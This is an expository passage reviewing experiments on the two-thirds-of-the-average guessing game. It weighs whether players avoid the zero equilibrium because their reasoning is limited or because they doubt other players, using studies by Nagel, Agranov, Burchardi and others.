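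Very few players choose 0 in the two-person game. Grosskopf and Nagel had 132 first-year students in Barcelona, none with formal training in game theory, play in pairs with p = 2/3. Only 13 (10%) chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. The prize was small. In the early sessions it was 100 pesetas, enough for a coffee in the university cafeteria. But *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) found that a large majority of economic researchers at conferences, a sophisticated group, also avoided 0.

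Grosskopf and Nagel infer that limited reasoning, not doubt about others, is also the main reason for high guesses in large groups. This goes a little further than the result allows. A student could work her way down to 0 by iterated best reply, fail to notice that the lower number always wins with two players, and guess 22 because she thinks her opponent will stop at 33. Doubt would then be her reason for avoiding 0, though a bad one. If she were right about her opponent, she would still win, since 22 beats 33 just as 0 does. So the 90% who avoided 0 had not seen, or not used, the fact that the lower number wins, but some of them may have been able to find the equilibrium of the larger game.

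### What the pairs learned in ten rounds

The students stayed in the same pairs for ten rounds. Grosskopf and Nagel varied what they learned after each round:

| Feedback after each round | Students | Chose 0 in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's number, the target and own winnings | 34 | 74% |
| Own winnings only | 46 | 26% |
| None | 52 | 25% |

With full feedback, most students ended at 0, but the median took seven rounds to get there. Someone who had understood why she lost would have gone to 0 at once. In the 124 cases where a student with full feedback had just lost a round, she chose 0 next only 18 times, and 12 of those times she was copying a partner who had just won with 0. In 48 cases she lowered her number but kept it above the one that had beaten her.

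A few students had a sudden insight. Six went straight to 0 after losing to a positive number and stayed there until the end. Of the eight who at some point copied a partner's 0, three later switched to other numbers. The students also had to write down a reason for each choice, and in one pair both ended at 0 for different reasons. One wrote in round seven that the lower number always wins and that nothing is lower than zero. The other wrote in round ten that he wanted to see whether 0 would work for him too, since his partner kept winning with it.

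Students who received no results did not tend to lower their numbers, unlike the players in Weber's larger groups. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people reach 0 mainly by adapting to what they see their partner do.

After the ten rounds, the students played four more as one group of 10 to 18 people, for a prize ten times as large. Those with full feedback raised their guesses when they joined the group. Most of this rise looks like a general tendency to start again from a higher number whenever a new game begins. Another 36 students played the two games in the opposite order, and they also raised their guesses when they moved from the group to pairs, where a higher number can only hurt. Doubt about the other players could still explain part of the rise in the group, because 0 is safe in a pair but usually loses in a larger group.

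Some students did behave as doubters would. Eight of the 34 who started in pairs went from 0 to a positive number on joining the group, and six of the 36 who started in the group went from a positive number to 0 in pairs. These 14 are a fifth of the 70 students. That share may overstate how many were doubters, since a student who had only copied her partner's 0 could also have switched to a positive number in the group.

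### Did the students misread the game?

The students in pairs may also have misunderstood the game. The instructions for the two versions were nearly identical, and a student who skims "two thirds of the mean" may picture a crowd even when she has one opponent. First guesses in pairs and in the large group were so similar that Grosskopf and Nagel could not detect a difference. If students treated the pair as a crowd, their guesses above 0 would not show that they were unable to reason further or that they doubted the others.

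Nagel helped test this objection in *The control of game form recognition in experiments* (Chou, McConnell and colleagues, 2009), in which the experimenters presented the two-player game in several ways. When the instructions described the game abstractly, some people did not recognise its form, meaning how choices lead to outcomes and payoffs. When the experimenters turned it into a simple, familiar game with the same structure, people did choose the dominant strategy. Chou and colleagues conclude that people can act strategically, and that experimenters lose control of a test of game theory if the players do not know which game they are in.

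This weakens the claim that people who avoid 0 lack some basic strategic ability, but it gives little support to the idea that they doubt their opponents. It also makes limited reasoning harder to define. A player who thinks for long enough can work out from the original rules that the lower number wins. In a familiar version of the game, she doesn't have to work this out. Whether we call the failure a misunderstanding or a limit of reasoning depends partly on whether we count working out the game's structure as reasoning.

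Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020), in *The one player guessing game*, removed the opponent. Each of 80 participants in Berlin, mostly undergraduates, named two numbers from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer each number was to two thirds of the average of the two. Someone who names 30 twice gets a target of 20 and misses it by 10 both times, while naming 0 twice hits the target exactly. Only 25 participants (31%) found this solution. The remaining 69% had no other player to doubt, so they either could not solve the puzzle or did not try hard enough.

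The same people then played in pairs. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner again paid by distance from the target, so 0 is no longer the best choice against every opponent. The best reply is half the number the partner will name. Of the 25 people who had solved the one-player puzzle, 24 chose 0, although a number close to 9 would have earned the most against the other participants. The 25 solvers did not earn significantly more than those who had failed to solve the puzzle.

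These people understood the equilibrium and had a financial reason to doubt that everyone else did, yet almost none of them guessed higher. However, they had just reached 0 as the answer to the puzzle, and they may have assumed that the others had too. Doing the puzzle changed behaviour, since the average guess in pairs was 13.5 after it and 27.8 among 80 people who had not done it first. Solvers might have allowed more for other people's mistakes if they had been playing against that second group.

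### Readers who described the equilibrium and guessed higher

The clearest evidence of doubt comes from readers of *Spektrum*, many of whom explained their entries. Nagel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 comments from those that described the reasoning all the way to 0, and compared them with the numbers their writers sent in:

| Number sent in | Readers |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 21 |
| Above 1 but below 10 | 19 |
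| 10 or more | 10 |

The 29 readers who guessed above the equilibrium knew the solution, so limited reasoning does not explain their guesses. Nagel and colleagues take this to confirm that rational players may avoid the equilibrium because they allow for other people's limits. Grosskopf and Nagel, citing the 2002 article, give a higher figure. They report that almost half of the newspaper readers who commented described the equilibrium, and that 80% of those chose another number because they expected some of the others not to choose 0.

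Most of these readers did not doubt the others enough. The average guess of all 50 was 6, so the 29 who guessed above the equilibrium must have averaged about 10. To reach the target of 14.72, a reader had to expect an average of 22, and most of the sample expected a much lower one.

Nagel and colleagues relate this result to "false consensus", a term from psychology for the assumption that other people reason as one does oneself. On this view, the 21 readers who sent in 0 to 1 misjudged the other entrants. A choice that looks perfectly rational can come from failing to realise how other people think, so a guess of 0 in a large group does not prove better strategic judgement than a guess of 15.

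Four fifths of the sample of people who had seen the equilibrium guessed below 10, so at most a fifth went back up to numbers like 22 or 33. This suggests that doubt about the other players explains the guesses between 1 and 10 better than it explains the clusters at 33 and 22.

This is less certain for Nagel's classroom in Bonn, where a student who had found the equilibrium had more reason than a *Spektrum* reader to doubt her rivals and could sensibly have raised her guess back to 22 or 25. Comments are also a biased source, since readers with a clever argument are more likely to write one down.

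### Changing the opponents

An experimenter can try to separate a player's own reasoning limit from her doubt about the other players by changing what she believes about them. If her guess reflects her own limit, it should stay the same when she believes she faces stronger opponents. If she was holding back because she expected little of the others, she should guess lower.

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, varied the opponents faced by 275 undergraduates at New York University, who played once in groups of eight with p = 2/3 and a prize of $10. One set of students played against each other. In a second set, each student took the place of one of eight economics graduate students who had played among themselves a few days before, and was told in the instructions that these opponents had training in such games. In a third set, each student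 played against seven computers that picked numbers at random from 0 to 100.

| Opponents | Students | Mean | Median | Guesses from 30 to 37 (level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 33 | 25% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 | 20% |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 | 49% |

The computers were level-0 players by design, and the students knew it. Any student who could reason at least one step should have guessed about 32, or 33 if she forgot to count her own number, no matter how many more steps she could take. About half did. Agranov and colleagues conclude that the other half could not give a best reply even when they knew exactly how their opponents would behave. That is a strong conclusion about ability to draw from a ten-minute exercise at the start of a lecture, where some students may not have bothered to work out an answer. But doubt about the other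 players cannot explain those guesses, because the instructions explained how the computers would play.

The effect of facing graduate students was smaller. The share of level-2 guesses rose only from 18% to 20%, and the share of level-3 guesses fell from 8% to 5%. The main difference was that 10% guessed below 1 against graduate students, while nobody did against fellow undergraduates. Apparently, a tenth of these students could find the equilibrium but used it only when they thought their opponents had found it too.

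A fourth experiment followed the same people across different opponents. Fifty-four students at the University of British Columbia each wrote down eight guesses, for groups that ranged from seven computers and no graduate students to seven graduate students and no computers. They learned no results in between. Almost all of them fell into two types:

| | Students | Mean guess, 7 computers | 4 computers, 3 graduates | 7 graduates |
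|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses fell or stayed level | 23 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 16.2 |
| Guesses went up and down | 24 | 46.4 | 43.6 | 45.4 |

Five of the other seven wrote the same number every time, and two raised their guesses.

By Nagel's intervals, the average student in the first row moved from level 1 to about level 3 on a single sheet of paper. The students' ability cannot have changed between the first line and the last. A guess of 16 is roughly the right reply to opponents who average 25, so these students did not expect the graduates to play the equilibrium either. When Agranov and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to all 54 students, the estimated average number of steps, τ, doubled from 0.81 against computers to 1.62 against graduate students. The same students produced both estimates, so τ cannot be read simply as a measure of how deeply a population can think.

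A lower guess against strong opponents does not quite prove that the player could have reasoned further than she did against weaker ones. The level-k model assumes that all players think they are a step ahead of the others, so it makes no prediction for someone who thinks her opponents are cleverer. Agranov and colleagues therefore add the assumption that an undergraduate expects graduates to be one level above her. A level-2 student would then expect them to name about 15 and would reply with about 10. A student could also write a smaller number without this reasoning, because the word "training" suggests one. The sheet listed the eight groups in order, which may have suggested that the answers should change in order too, although nearly half the students' answers did not.

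The level does not usefully describe the students in the second row. Their guesses changed by 16 points on average from one line to the next and stayed centred in the mid-forties whoever the opponents were.

Georganas, Healy and Weber found that players' levels did not persist across guessing games. They also told players when their opponent had the highest or lowest score on a quiz about strategic thinking. Some players adjusted their choices to a stronger opponent, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would adjust.

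### Guesses over three minutes

A player's level also depends on when the experimenter asks for the guess. In *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015) gave 60 students three minutes to guess two thirds of the average from an earlier game among eight undergraduates. The students chose from 100 numbered buttons on a screen and could change their number as often as they liked. The computer paid them for the number selected at one randomly chosen second, so they had reason to pick a number quickly and to switch as soon as they thought of a better one.

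Students who chose a number above 64 at any time after the first 40 seconds counted as naive, because numbers that high are dominated and the students had had time to notice this. By this rule, 28 of the 60 (47%) were naive. Their choices averaged 51.6 over the three minutes and were close to 50 on average in each minute. These results closely fit the standard assumption that level-0 choices average about 50, and they come from observing people's choices over time instead of fitting a curve to their final guesses.

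The remaining students lowered their guesses as they thought. They switched 9 times on average and made their last change after about 97 seconds, while the naive students switched 51 times and continued almost to the end. For the whole group, the mean guess was 41.7 after 30 seconds and 36.7 after 180. Separate groups making an ordinary guess averaged 42.8 when given 30 seconds and 36.4 when given 180, so paying students for their guess at a random second does not seem to have distorted the results.

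A student's final guess may not show how the student reached it. Three students ended on 33, the level-1 guess, after completely different paths. Only about a tenth of the students finished above 64, so an experimenter who saw only the final guesses would have missed most of the naive players and probably assigned some of them to level 1 or 2.

The 47% depends on the rule for counting players as naive. A curious student who briefly clicks on 80 in the second minute counts as naive, and some people vary their choices when they have to answer the same question repeatedly. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman found similar results when they started counting after 60 or 90 seconds. They also note that the rule can miss naive players, since someone who picks at random may never go above 64.

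For the students who did improve, the measured level depended on how long they had been thinking, and a researcher who stopped them after half a minute would have classified many of them lower. But more time did not help everyone. An early version of the work, *The Process of Choice in Guessing Games* (2010), reports significant differences between individuals in how much their sophistication grew as they thought. The ability to improve with more time may be more of a personal trait than the level itself.

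### Messages between team-mates

Burchardi and Penczynski obtained more direct evidence of players' reasoning by having them play in teams. Each player sent her teammate a suggested number and a message arguing for it, so she had a reason to explain her thinking clearly. The researchers assigned a level to the argument, so they could classify even a guess that fell between Nagel's intervals.

A player's messages can reveal beliefs that her guess alone does not. If she writes that the logical answer is 0 but that the others will not get there, her guess of 22 reflects doubt about them. If she writes only that the others will choose 33, she has used two steps, and we still do not know whether she could have used a third. An argument therefore shows a player's minimum ability but not her maximum, because someone trying to persuade a partner has no reason to include steps that she does not need.

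Burchardi and Penczynski's estimate of the share of non-strategic players is lower than the comparable figures from the other experiments:

| What people had to do | Share who did not |
|---|---|
| Give a strategic argument to a team-mate | About 33% |
| Avoid numbers above 64 after 40 seconds | 47% |
| Reply correctly to seven random computers | 51% |
| Solve the game against themselves | 69% |
| Name 0 against one opponent | 90% |

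The participants and payments differed between experiments, so the exact order means little. But the results vary too widely to divide people simply into those who can reason and those who can't. A person may be able to explain one step of reasoning to a partner and still not see that 0 always wins in a two-player game. In the first three rows, between a third and a half of the participants failed a task that didn't require them to judge how far other people reason, so doubt about the other players is a plausible explanation only for the rest.

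Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, allow even the limit c to change. In their model, people act as if they weigh the cost of further reasoning, which depends on their sophistication, against its benefit, which depends on the game's payoffs. A player's action depends both on how far she has reasoned and, separately, on what she believes about her opponent's limit. Higher stakes should then make people reason further, while cleverer opponents should make them use more of the reasoning they have already done. These effects are hard to separate in the guessing game, because a player who sees a larger prize may also expect everyone else to think harder. Either effect could explain the slight fall in guesses that Camerer reports for larger prizes.
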